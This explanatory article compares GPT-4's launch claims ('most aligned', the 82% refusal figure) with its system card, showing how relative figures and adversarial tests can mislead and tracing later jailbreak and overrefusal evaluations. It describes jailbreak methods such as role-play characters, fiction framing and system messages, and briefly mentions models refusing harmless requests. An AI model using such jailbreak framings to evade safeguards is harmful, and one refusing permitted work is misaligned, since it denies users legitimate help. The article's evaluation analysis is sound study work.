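# GPT-4's launch claims and its system card: "most aligned model" and "brittle" mitigations

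## What did OpenAI release on 14 March 2023?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on 14 March 2023 along with several texts about it. Some of these presented the model to customers and the public as an advance in both safety and ability. The system card, about sixty pages long, described the model's risks and how well OpenAI's safeguards against them worked.

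### The model and its first users

GPT-4 accepts text and images and produces text, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI mostly compared it with GPT-3.5, which, according to Business Insider, had powered ChatGPT until that day. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test takers and GPT-3.5 in the bottom tenth. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4% of the questions right and GPT-3.5 got 70.0%.

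The name "GPT-3.5" covers more than one model, which is worth remembering whenever a figure is relative to it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* has a good example. Human labellers compared answers to 5,214 prompts from real users, without knowing which model had written which answer. They preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of prompts when the rival was one version of GPT-3.5, but on only 61.1% when it was GPT-3.5 Turbo. (These percentages concern everyday helpfulness. In the technical report OpenAI explains that it had first removed prompts with disallowed or sensitive content.)

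The technical report does not disclose the model's size, the hardware or amount of computation OpenAI used, how it built the dataset, or details of the training method. OpenAI cites both competition and safety as reasons for withholding this information. Outsiders could try the model and read OpenAI's descriptions of it, but they could not inspect how it was made.

OpenAI limited access to GPT-4 on the first day. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the chatbot's paid tier, could use it up to a usage cap. Developers who wanted to build it into their own products had to join a waitlist for the API, the interface through which their programs would send requests to the model. OpenAI began inviting some of them that day. Developers who contributed tests to OpenAI Evals, a testing framework the company made public at the same time, got priority, according to OpenAI's notice on its developer forum. Researchers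 studying AI's effects on society or AI alignment could apply for subsidised access. Only one partner could use image input.

Some people had been using GPT-4 for weeks without knowing it. Microsoft confirmed on release day that the preview of its new Bing search engine ran on a version of GPT-4 customised for search, and that anyone who had tried the preview in the previous six weeks had already used the model, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI releases GPT-4 and Bing Chat upgraded*.

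### From predicting words to refusing requests

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learned to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, taken from public sources such as the internet and from data OpenAI had licensed. OpenAI notes that this text contains correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, strong and weak reasoning, and many ideologies. The resulting base model is good at little besides continuing text. Given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, because some text, such as exam papers, has one question after another.

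The second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare alternative responses to the same prompt, and their choices are used to train a separate program, called a reward model, that estimates how much a human rater would like a given response. OpenAI then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. In OpenAI's account of the training, "aligned" mostly meant that the model's behaviour should match what the user wants, within limits set by the company. Writers on AI safety often use the word more broadly, to discuss whether a very capable system would pursue the goals its makers intended. A reader new to the field can easily mistake the narrow meaning for the broad one.

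RLHF changes the model's behavior far more than its abilities. In OpenAI's tests, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice parts of exams, and OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pre-training. So a finished model that declines to explain something dangerous may still have the knowledge to do so.

Refusal training, part of this second stage, teaches the model to decline requests. OpenAI added a further reward for refusing requests for disallowed content, which its usage policies forbid the model to produce. A model rewarded only for refusing might learn to refuse almost everything, so OpenAI also used the reward to discourage refusals of permitted requests. Sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, are a separate category, which the model may respond to only in the way OpenAI's policies prescribe.

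A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around this training. A user might ask the model to play a character who has no rules, or put the forbidden request inside a piece of fiction. The request is the same, but its wording is less like the examples the model was trained to refuse.

GPT-4 also came with system messages, which are instructions an application's developer writes to set how the model behaves in that application. The developer of a homework helper, for example, could tell the model to give hints instead of full solutions. Developers could write these messages from the first day, and OpenAI promised that ChatGPT users would get the feature soon after. Because system messages have so much influence over the model's behaviour, they are useful both to honest developers and to anyone trying to make the model act against its training.

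Red teaming is structured testing in which people take an attacker's point of view and try to make a system fail. In a later submission to NIST, the American standards institute, OpenAI distinguished internal red teaming by a company's own staff, external red teaming by outsiders, and automated red teaming, in which AI models generate the attacks. OpenAI used both its own staff and outside experts for GPT-4. It conceded in a footnote to the system card that "red team" was a loose label for this work, because much of it was stress testing and searching for unusual cases.

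OpenAI also built automated evaluations for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice. Each evaluation uses prompts designed to draw out one kind of content, and classifiers and human reviewers check whether the model's responses contain it. While red teaming finds failures that nobody had thought to count, these evaluations give a rate that can be compared across versions of a model.

### Seven months between training and release

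According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. That month the company began recruiting outside experts to probe the model, and it eventually engaged more than 50. They came from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI chose them for their research or experience in these areas. It acknowledged that this skewed the group towards people with advanced education or industry careers, typically with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and expected this to affect which risks they looked for and how they interpreted them.

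OpenAI staff carried out adversarial testing of the release version of GPT-4 on 10 March 2023, four days before its launch. They had tested several similar versions in the preceding months, and OpenAI (2023) said on the product page that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer. The outside experts had worked with early versions and precursors whose safeguards were still in development. Their findings shaped the released version but are weaker evidence of how it behaved once the safeguards were finished.

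The system card focuses on two versions of the model. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4-early to follow instructions, with minimal safety measures. GPT-4-launch, the version OpenAI released, has further fine-tuning for helpfulness and harmlessness and the safeguards that the card describes.

When OpenAI discusses risks in the system card, it often reports the behaviour of GPT-4-early, because this version shows GPT-4's risks with few mitigations in place. The base model would have shown them with even fewer, but the expert testers found it hard to use effectively because it does not reliably follow instructions.

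Some of the most disturbing findings in the system card, such as better help with planning attacks or with finding websites that sell illegal goods, concern GPT-4-early before OpenAI had put its mitigations in place. (A mitigation is any measure meant to reduce harm from the model, from refusal training to monitoring users.) OpenAI reports that both GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch continued to reinforce social biases. It also states that it cherry-picked the card's sample responses to illustrate particular kinds of harm, so they don't show how often such responses occur. The card doesn't cover image input or custom fine-tuning, where a customer trains the model further on the customer's own data.

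### The texts of that day

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced GPT-4 on Twitter with a link to the company's research post, as AIwire's *GPT-4 Has Arrived* (2023) reported. His announcement, the product page and the research post are the launch messages. OpenAI released the technical report and the system card the same day. The five texts differ greatly in length.

| Text | Form | Rough length |
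|---|---|---|
| Altman's post | A thread of short messages on Twitter | 200 words |
| Product page | A web page presenting GPT-4 to customers | 350 words |
| Research post | A web article with charts and examples | 3,000 words |
| Technical report | A paper in PDF | 98 pages, including the system card |
| System card | A PDF of its own, also attached to the technical report | 60 pages |

In a blog entry the same evening, Willison (2023) gave the technical report's length as 98 pages. He found the appendices particularly interesting, partly for their examples of harmful outputs before and after OpenAI tried to suppress them. The system card takes up about three fifths of the 98 pages. It is easy to miss because it comes after the report's own appendix, although OpenAI mentions it in the report's introduction.

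### Where system cards come from

The system card was still a new kind of document in 2023. It developed from the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* while most of them worked at Google. They objected that companies released machine-learning models with very little information about where they worked and where they failed, so people discovered the faults only after the models were in use. They gave the example of commercial face recognition, whose disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women were found this way. They wanted models to come with something like the datasheets that makers of electronic components already published, which show how a part performs under different conditions.

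"Model Cards for Model Reporting" describes a model card as a record of one or two pages. The card names the model's developer and version, its intended uses and users, the uses for which it is unsuitable, the data and measures used to evaluate it, and the results for different groups of people. The paper compares the entry on unsuitable uses to the warning labels on food and toys. Its intended readers include software developers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions. The paper also allows companies to keep proprietary training techniques private.

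In February 2022, Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* argued that a card for a single model leaves out too much, because a product usually combines several models with other technology, and the same image classifier may flag harmful posts in one place and help recommend posts in another. Meta's pilot card, which it hoped both experts and nonexperts would understand, covered the system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. The accompanying technical paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), set the aim of showing how a system's components interact and use different pieces of data. Meta also warned that a card with too much detail could help people attack the system it describes.

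OpenAI followed with its own precedent in April 2022, a document on the risks and limitations of its image generator DALL·E 2, which it was then previewing to a limited number of trusted users. The document's title did not include "system card", but the link to it in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* leads to a file of that name. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI cites all three precedents in a footnote and adds that its analysis often covers the whole system, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

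By then the format had grown well beyond a page or two of test results. The GPT-4 card is much closer to a risk assessment, with long discussions of possible harms, an account of the testing and a description of the safeguards. OpenAI was assessing its own product, although outsiders contributed findings and commented on drafts. It thanked the expert testers by name and stated that their participation was not an endorsement of its release plans. OpenAI has continued to publish system cards, and its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), for a video generator, has sections on red teaming and safety evaluations.

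## What did the launch messages claim, and which limits did they admit?

In each of the three launch messages, OpenAI or Altman compared GPT-4 favourably with the company's earlier models and admitted limits, but some admissions were much more specific than others. Altman admitted in general terms that the model was flawed. On the product page, OpenAI listed attacks on the model among a few known limitations. In the research post, the company said that people could still get GPT-4 to misbehave and named the easiest way to do it.

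### Altman's post

Altman opened his thread by calling GPT-4 "our most capable and aligned model yet". In the same message, after saying where people could get it and linking to the research post, he called it "still flawed, still limited" and wrote that it "still seems more impressive on first use" than "after you spend more time with it". The wording is certain because OnMSFT's *OpenAI head Sam Altman announces ChatGPT-4* (2023) embedded the message the same day.

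The caveat appears close to the claim, but it is vague. Altman didn't specify what GPT-4 was flawed at, and his remark about first impressions concerns how able the model seems to an ordinary user, which has little to do with whether a determined user can talk it into breaking its rules. *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) reports that he had also been lowering expectations before the launch by suggesting that people would be disappointed. "Still flawed" was probably mostly a warning about GPT-4's abilities, though the phrase could also cover its safety.

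Later in the thread, Altman also wrote that GPT-4 "hallucinates significantly less" than earlier models, meaning that it less often presents invented facts as true, and that it is "less biased". He gave no figures for either claim. The only safety problem he mentioned concerned image input, which OpenAI was holding back because it needed time "to mitigate the safety challenges".

He also promoted system messages, giving the example of an AI that always answers in the style of Shakespeare. He didn't mention that the same feature made GPT-4 easier to attack, which OpenAI acknowledged in the article he linked to.

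### The product page

At the top of the product page, OpenAI described GPT-4 as its most advanced system, "producing safer and more useful responses". Lower down it wrote: "We spent 6 months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned." It reported that GPT-4 was "82% less likely" than GPT-3.5 to answer when someone asked for disallowed content, and "40% more likely to produce factual responses". OpenAI disclosed that these results came from "our internal evaluations", but customers couldn't tell what the tests contained. Both figures are relative to GPT-3.5, so they don't show how often GPT-4 itself failed.

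OpenAI said in the research post that it spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model, but in the system card it counted eight months of "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch. The two counts can both be right, because the eight months cover a broader set of activities.

OpenAI followed the figures with three short paragraphs on its safety work. It said it had used more human feedback, including some from ChatGPT users, and had applied lessons from the use of its earlier models. It had also used GPT-4 to help produce training data and improve its classifiers. It said more than 50 experts had provided "early feedback", which understates their role, since OpenAI wrote in the research post that it had engaged them "to adversarially test the model". As an example of the result, it said it had collected extra data to improve GPT-4's refusals of requests about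 making dangerous chemicals.

In the product page's "Limitations" section, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 still had many known limitations the company was working on, "such as social biases, hallucinations, and adversarial prompts". Adversarial prompts are inputs written to make a model go wrong, and jailbreaks are one kind. This is the page's only reference to attacks.

Adversarial prompts are an odd entry in the list of limitations, because bias and hallucination are faults in the model's output, while an adversarial prompt is something a person does to the model. The limitation is that such prompts work, which OpenAI left readers to infer. A customer who didn't know the term could have read the whole page without realising that the 82% figure might not hold against a user trying to get around the refusals.

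The caveat also appears some distance from the claim. About 140 words separate the safety figures from the "Limitations" section, including the three paragraphs on safety work, a note on customers' products and a line about research.

The quotations above come from the copy of the product page that the Internet Archive saved at 16:57 UTC on launch day. The version on OpenAI's site in August 2026 had the same safety figures and sentence about limitations. It differed in smaller ways, such as the order of some sections and a note that the page dates from 2023.

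### The research post

In the first paragraph of the research post, OpenAI wrote that six months of work had produced its "best-ever results (though far from perfect)" on factuality, steerability (how readily a developer can set the model's task and style) and "refusing to go outside of guardrails". A few lines earlier, it had qualified its claim about ability in the same way, describing GPT-4 as performing at human level on various exams and benchmarks "while less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

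The section on steerability contains the most useful warning for anyone worried about attacks. OpenAI wrote that system messages let developers customise the model a great deal "within bounds". It then promised improvements and admitted in parentheses that "system messages are the easiest way to “jailbreak” the current model" and that "the adherence to the bounds is not perfect".

OpenAI released the feature while acknowledging that it was the weakest point in the model's defences. The disclosure is candid but easy to miss, because it appears outside the section headed "Risks & mitigations".

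That later section repeats the 82% figure, this time as a decrease in "the model's tendency to respond to requests for disallowed content". OpenAI also reported there that GPT-4 handled sensitive requests in line with company policy 29% more often than GPT-3.5, a figure missing from the product page. OpenAI did not repeat the product page's words "internal evaluations" beside these numbers, so the product page is more careful on this point.

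In the next paragraph, OpenAI wrote that its changes to the model "increase the difficulty of eliciting bad behavior but doing so is still possible". It said that jailbreaks still existed and could produce content that broke its usage guidelines. It added that these safeguards will have to become extremely reliable as the "risk per token" of AI systems rises (a token is a small piece of text that a model reads or writes). For now, OpenAI advised supplementing them with measures such as "monitoring for abuse". OpenAI was in effect conceding that refusal training was not enough protection by itself, however large the improvement over GPT-3.5.

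OpenAI also admitted that GPT-4 was "not fully reliable" and had limitations similar to those of earlier GPT models. It recommended "great care", especially where mistakes would have serious consequences, and suggested human review, giving the model extra context, or avoiding such uses altogether. It warned that GPT-4 could accept obvious falsehoods from a user and introduce security vulnerabilities into code.

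The research post also describes the 40% figure differently. The product page said GPT-4 was 40% more likely to produce factual responses, while the research post said it "scores 40% higher" than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's "internal adversarial factuality evaluations". An adversarial evaluation uses questions chosen to make a model err, so a higher score doesn't show that everyday answers are 40% more likely to be factual. A customer who read only the product page could not have known that the test was adversarial.

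OpenAI reported a trade-off that complicates the word "aligned": post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, improved one aspect of GPT-4's truthfulness and damaged another. The base model was highly calibrated, meaning that its confidence closely matched its accuracy, and post-training reduced this. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely are right. Post-training improved results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can separate facts from tempting falsehoods. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test, but GPT-4 was much better after RLHF.

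Readers on the forum LessWrong picked out OpenAI's sentence on calibration, and one called it "weird and concerning". Another was less troubled, arguing that if a model gives answer A an 80% chance of being right and answer B 20%, a user probably wants it to answer A every time, rather than B one time in five. That is a fair defence of how the model picks its answers, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know how far to trust them. The same commenter accepted that the trained model might do worse when asked to estimate a probability.

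The research post now on OpenAI's site is a later copy, so it helps to check it against quotations from the time. Willison (2023) copied part of the opening onto his blog on launch day, including "(though far from perfect)", and TechPowerUp's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-4, Claims to Outperform Humans in Certain Academic Benchmarks* (2023) reprinted the same words a day later. The newsletter writer thezvi quoted the 82% and 29% figures and the sentence on jailbreaks in *AI #4*. A lightly reworded copy of OpenAI's text on GitHub, with screenshots named with the date 15 March 2023, contains the remark about system messages. All of these agree with the later copy. The words "still possible" come from the later copy, where they appear just before the jailbreak sentence that thezvi quoted.

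### The claims beside their caveats

The research post takes up several rows in this table because OpenAI attached separate caveats to separate claims in it.

| Claim | Figure | Caveat | Distance between claim and caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's post: "our most capable and aligned model yet" | None for safety | "still flawed, still limited" | Same message, one sentence between them |
| Product page: "safer and more aligned" | 82% and 40%, "on our internal evaluations" | "adversarial prompts", in a list of known limitations | About 140 words, in a separate section |
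| Research post: "best-ever results" | None in that sentence | "(though far from perfect)" | None: the caveat interrupts the claim |
| Research post: developers can customise the model "within bounds" | None | System messages are "the easiest way" to jailbreak it | Next sentence |
| Research post: GPT-4 "significantly reduces hallucinations" | 40% higher score on adversarial tests | "still a real issue" | Same sentence |
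| Research post: less tendency to respond to requests for disallowed content | 82%, with 29% for sensitive requests | Eliciting bad behaviour is "still possible", and jailbreaks exist | Next paragraph |

OpenAI gave much fuller caveats in its research post than on its product page. In the post's section on risks, which Altman's announcement linked to, it acknowledged that jailbreaks worked. This was much the same concession as in the system card, where OpenAI wrote that its mitigations "have limitations". A common version of the story, in which OpenAI praised GPT-4's safety in its marketing and confined the bad news to a long technical document, leaves out the research post's admissions.

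The research post is several times as long as the product page, which explains some of the difference, but I doubt it explains all of it.

OpenAI warned in about a dozen words that system messages were the easiest way to jailbreak the model, and a sentence that short would have fitted on the product page. Altman included a caveat in a single tweet.

Two other announcements that day used wording close to the opening of the research post but left out its caveat, "though far from perfect". Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, called GPT-4 "our best-ever model on factuality, steerability, and safety" in a post that the education blogger Christian reproduced. On its developer forum, OpenAI announced "our best-ever results on capabilities and alignment".

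The claim also became broader. In the research post, OpenAI reported its best results on "refusing to go outside of guardrails", a fairly narrow matter of whether the model declines what it should. Murati called this third item "safety", and the forum announcement used "alignment". Both terms are much broader, and a model can be good at refusing requests while having other safety problems.

### Most aligned compared with what?

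Altman called GPT-4 "our" most aligned model "yet", which compares it with OpenAI's own earlier models. OpenAI also measured the safety figures of 82%, 29% and 40% against GPT-3.5. It specified its "latest" GPT-3.5 for the 40%, but for the other two it said only "GPT-3.5", a name that covered more than one model.

OpenAI compared GPT-4's abilities with those of other companies' models. In the research post, it reported results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, after translating it into 26 languages. In 24 of them, GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM did in English. OpenAI offered no such comparison for refusals or resistance to jailbreaks, and it did not claim in the launch messages that GPT-4 was safer than a competitor's model or met a standard set by anyone outside the company.

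"Most aligned" is a modest claim, because a model with serious weaknesses could satisfy it if its predecessors were worse. Altman also paired "aligned" with "capable", and OpenAI wrote in the research post that GPT-4's additional capabilities "lead to new risk surfaces", meaning new ways for things to go wrong. A model that refuses harmful requests more often than its predecessor may also give more competent help when it fails to refuse. The launch figures don't measure that help, because they count only how often the model responded.

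## What does the 82% figure measure?

The 82% figure is a relative reduction, meaning the fall in a rate as a share of its old value. OpenAI never wrote out the two rates behind it, so readers learned how much GPT-4 had improved on its predecessor at refusing requests for disallowed content, but not how often it still failed to refuse them.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the test

The system card has the fullest description, though it is short. During training, OpenAI ran automated evaluations on successive versions of the model, using prompts written to draw out forbidden content. It focused these evaluations on areas that it considered high risk and was already targeting with its safety training.

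That is a sensible way to guide training, but it means OpenAI tested GPT-4 in the areas it had worked hardest to improve. The result may therefore make the model look better than a test on harmful requests in general would.

The card also has a bar chart of what OpenAI called the "incorrect behavior rate" of text-davinci-003, gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4 on "a challenging set of prompts", with separate bars for disallowed and sensitive prompts. This chart is the only place where OpenAI showed the absolute rates behind the 82%, but the bars have no printed values. The vertical axis stops at 50%. If GPT-3.5 failed on no more than half of the disallowed prompts, an 82% reduction puts GPT-4's failure rate at 9% or less, possibly far less.

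OpenAI didn't give the number of prompts or a margin of error, so readers can't tell how precise the 82% figure is. If the old model failed 11 times and the new one twice, the reduction would be 82%. One more failure by the new model would make it 73%, and one fewer would make it 91%. With thousands of prompts and hundreds of failures, a single response would barely change the percentage.

The chart also leaves it unclear which GPT-3.5 model was the baseline, because both text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo belong to that family. The choice could matter. In the preference test, GPT-4's margin above 50% was about half as large against GPT-3.5 Turbo as against the other version.

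OpenAI also did not define "incorrect behavior". When it graded responses during training, it distinguished refusals in the wrong style, such as evasive ones, from responses containing disallowed content. If the chart counts refusals in the wrong style as incorrect, some of the failures were harmless. The sentence about the 82% refers only to responding to requests, which suggests that the count excludes those refusals.

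In the published texts, OpenAI doesn't state whether the set included jailbreaks, which is the most important omission for anyone interested in the "brittle" mitigations. "Challenging" could mean that it did, but OpenAI discussed jailbreaks separately and gave no success rate for them, which makes it more likely that the prompts were mostly direct requests.

Just before the 82% figure in the system card, OpenAI wrote that its safety work had made GPT-4 safer than versions of the model without that work. Comparing GPT-4-early with GPT-4-launch would be the natural evidence for this. OpenAI instead compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, a different model with its own safety training, so the 82% figure doesn't isolate the effect of the new mitigations.

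### What an 82% reduction could mean in practice

The calculation is simple:

relative reduction = 1 − (new rate ÷ old rate)

Suppose GPT-3.5 answered 50 of 1,000 forbidden requests, or 5%. An 82% reduction leaves 18% of the old rate, so GPT-4 would answer 9 of the 1,000, or 0.9%.

Now suppose that one person makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 0.9% chance of working. The chance that all of them fail is 0.991 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 40%. The chance that at least one works is therefore

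1 − 0.991^100 ≈ 60%

The same person would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once against the hypothetical GPT-3.5. GPT-4 is 82% less likely to answer any one request, but the persistent user's chance of at least one success is only about 40% lower. However, the average number of attempts needed for a first success rises from 20 to about 111.

The same 82% is compatible with very different levels of safety, depending on where GPT-3.5 started. All the rates in this table are hypothetical.

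| GPT-3.5 answers | GPT-4 answers, after an 82% reduction | Chance of at least one answer from GPT-4 in 100 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | More than 99.9% |
| 20% | 3.6% | 97% |
| 5% | 0.9% | 60% |
| 1% | 0.18% | 16% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the odds of success can be higher or lower than those in the table. Someone who sends the same prompt repeatedly may just get the same refusal, while a person who studies each refusal and rewords the request will probably do better.

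### Why an average can miss a jailbreak

The calculation above assumes an attacker draws prompts at random from OpenAI's test set. Real attackers choose their prompts, and they can reuse and share any that work.

Two models tested on the same 1,000 prompts could each fail on nine of them and score 0.9%. The first fails on nine unrelated prompts, and it refuses again if any of them is changed slightly. The second fails only on prompts that open with a certain role-play script, but anyone who knows the script can use it to make the model answer anything. If the testers had never thought of that script, the second model would have had a perfect score.

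An average over a fixed set of prompts weights them all equally, but an attacker cares only about the prompt that works best. Testers have to search for a reliable jailbreak to find out whether one exists, and even a long search that finds nothing doesn't prove there is none. OpenAI already knew that GPT-4 had one, because its system card includes examples of jailbreaks that worked on the release version.

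Even if the 82% figure is accurate, it is weak evidence about how GPT-4 responds to a determined attacker. It is better evidence about people who ask plainly for something forbidden and give up when the model refuses. A large drop in how often the model complies with them is a real gain, and they presumably far outnumber people who write jailbreaks. The figure is still an imperfect guide to their requests, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts rather than a sample of what users typed.

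### Sensitive requests and toxic text

OpenAI published several other figures alongside the 82%, including 29% for sensitive requests. The 82% is a fall in failures and the 29% is a rise in successes, so the two can't be compared directly.

It is also unclear whether 29% is a relative increase or a gain in percentage points. If GPT-3.5 handled 60% of sensitive requests correctly, GPT-4 would handle about 77% correctly with a relative increase of 29%, or 89% with a gain of 29 points.

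On either reading, GPT-3.5 must have mishandled at least 22% of the sensitive prompts, because otherwise the improvement would put GPT-4's rate of correct responses above 100%.

The toxicity result is much clearer because OpenAI gave both rates. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset of 100,000 sentence snippets from the web, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time and GPT-3.5 6.48% of the time. That is an absolute reduction of 5.75 percentage points and a relative reduction of 89%, which is larger than the 82% on the product page.

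OpenAI left this figure off the product page, although it would have looked at least as good there. It doesn't measure refusals, because the prompts are snippets from web pages rather than requests for help with a crime. A model that never produces an insult could still explain how to make a weapon.

### "40% more likely" to be factual

The 40% figure that OpenAI advertised on the product page was GPT-4's improvement in score on adversarial factuality tests. In the technical report, OpenAI described what appears to be the same result as a gain of 19 percentage points over its latest GPT-3.5 model. The tests covered nine categories, and a perfect score meant that reviewers judged that every answer agreed with an ideal human response.

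If the 40% and the 19 points describe the same result, GPT-3.5 would have scored about 47.5%, since 19 is 40% of 47.5, and GPT-4 about 66.5%. GPT-4 would then have failed on roughly a third of the questions. Its everyday error rate was probably lower, since the tests were adversarial. Still, a customer who read "40% more likely to produce factual responses" would have little reason to suspect a failure rate close to one third.

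In the system card OpenAI divided the matter in two. GPT-4 scored 19 points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding open-domain hallucinations, which are confident false statements about the world. It scored 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations, where the model has to work from a given text and adds things that aren't in it. A summary that mentions an event missing from the original article is an example. (These 29 points have nothing to do with the 29% for sensitive requests.)

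OpenAI also used different methods for the two kinds of error. For open-domain errors, it started from real responses flagged as false and prepared corrected versions where it could. For closed-domain errors, it used human reviewers and GPT-4 itself as an automatic grader. It had also used GPT-4 to find and rewrite closed-domain hallucinations for the training data, so a blind spot in GPT-4's judgement could have affected both the training and part of the test. The human reviews offer some protection against this.

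On TruthfulQA, a public test of common falsehoods, OpenAI gave approximate absolute scores of 60% after its work on hallucinations and 30% for an earlier version. It acknowledged in the technical report that it had not checked whether its RLHF data included questions from this test.

### The preference test and its missing prompts

People preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of prompts. OpenAI presented this result as evidence that GPT-4 follows users' intentions better, but readers can easily mistake it for a safety measure because it appears directly after the safety figures in the system card. Whether it is relevant to safety depends on which prompts were in the test, and OpenAI's two accounts of those prompts differ.

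OpenAI wrote in the technical report that it had filtered out very short prompts, very common prompts, and disallowed or sensitive material, including personal information, sexual content and hate speech. The matching footnote in the system card is otherwise almost identical, but it mentions only the removal of personal information.

The simplest explanation is that the system card has a shortened version of the note. If so, the labellers never judged how GPT-4 handled a forbidden request, and the 70.2% has no bearing on refusals. If the card's version is complete, some forbidden requests may have remained among the prompts. The result would then be harder to interpret, because OpenAI asked the labellers whether a response was what the user would have wanted, and a correct refusal could lose to a harmful answer by that standard.

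### How OpenAI has reported refusals since

OpenAI has since filled most of the gaps it left in 2023. Its 2024 card for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, described a standard set of disallowed requests and a harder "challenge" set. OpenAI also tested for overrefusal, where a model turns down a harmless request, such as translating "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish. This matters because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on disallowed content. OpenAI reported no rate of unnecessary refusals alongside the 82% figure.

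OpenAI (2025) gave absolute scores for both refusals and jailbreaks in the GPT-4.5 system card. The comparison with GPT-4o, an earlier model, illustrates why the two need separate tests. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed requests, standard set | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Disallowed requests, harder set | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Harmless requests answered, standard set | 0.71 | 0.71 |
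| Jailbreaks collected from human red teamers | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Red-teaming prompts created against o3-mini | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Red-teaming prompts created for the deep research tool | 0.40 | 0.46 |

For StrongReject, OpenAI reported how safe a model was against the 10% of jailbreak techniques that worked best on each prompt. GPT-4.5 scored 0.34 on this test, though it produced safe responses to 99% of the standard requests. Someone who knew only the 99% figure would have greatly overestimated how well the model resisted a skilled attacker.

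The standard set also shows how a relative figure can mislead. GPT-4o gave an unsafe response to 2% of the requests and GPT-4.5 to 1%. If OpenAI had reported a relative figure, as it did for GPT-4 in 2023, it could have announced that GPT-4.5 was 50% less likely to respond unsafely, even though GPT-4.5 scored slightly lower than GPT-4o on StrongReject. OpenAI instead wrote that the two models were generally on par.

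The low scores on the red-teaming prompts should also be read with care. OpenAI created the first of these sets by attacking o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and keeping prompts that caused trouble, so it is not surprising that o3-mini scored only 0.26 on them.

By 2026 OpenAI's newer models scored so close to perfect on the standard set that it no longer distinguished them well. OpenAI replaced it with difficult conversations based on real use, including cases its existing models handled poorly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for an August update, warns that error rates on these conversations are "not representative of average production traffic". The same warning would have helped readers of the GPT-4 chart.

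OpenAI added a different test to estimate what happens in ordinary use. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model write the final response again, and labelled the results automatically. It did the same for GPT-5.5. OpenAI called the estimates imperfect, partly because what people ask changes over time, but they show roughly how often a typical user gets disallowed content, which the 82% figure couldn't show.

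OpenAI's jailbreak tests have changed even more. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for a fixed set of attacks, with 95% confidence intervals. Other AI models wrote the attacks, and half the attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. This makes it harder for a model to do well merely by recognising familiar attacks.

A second test uses attackers that read the model's replies and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI gives the attacker n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is much closer to a real attack, where the attacker needs to succeed only once. The hypothetical GPT-4 from the example above, with a failure rate of 0.9%, would pass about 40% of the time if the attacker made 100 independent attempts. In the August card, OpenAI called its results from a similar test "directional rather than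 definitive" because it was still revising the method.

OpenAI runs these tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards that a finished product adds. A real attacker would have to get past those too.

OpenAI still used a relative figure when it launched GPT-5, writing that the model's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. This time it named the exact baseline and specified that the model had web search and that the prompts were representative of ChatGPT traffic.

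*Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post by OpenAI, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a relative reduction of 79%. That is close to GPT-4's 82%, but because the post gives absolute rates, readers can see that about one request in twelve still worked.

None of this lets us work out GPT-4's position. OpenAI warns in its 2026 cards that scores from older cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because it keeps changing its policies, prompts and graders.

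Newer models aren't always better at resisting jailbreaks either. OpenAI disclosed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in the card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which thezvi quoted at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI had responded by adjusting where both models refuse high-risk requests, which thezvi considered a partial fix.

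## What did the system card say about the mitigations?

In the system card's abstract, OpenAI wrote that its "mitigations and processes" changed GPT-4's behaviour and prevented certain kinds of misuse, but were "limited and remain brittle in some cases". A brittle safeguard works on the inputs it was built for but fails on different ones. OpenAI's statement covers everything it did to reduce harm, including monitoring and usage policies. Most of the supporting detail is about refusal training, and OpenAI admitted different weaknesses in each of several steps of that training.

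### Filtering, imitation and ranking

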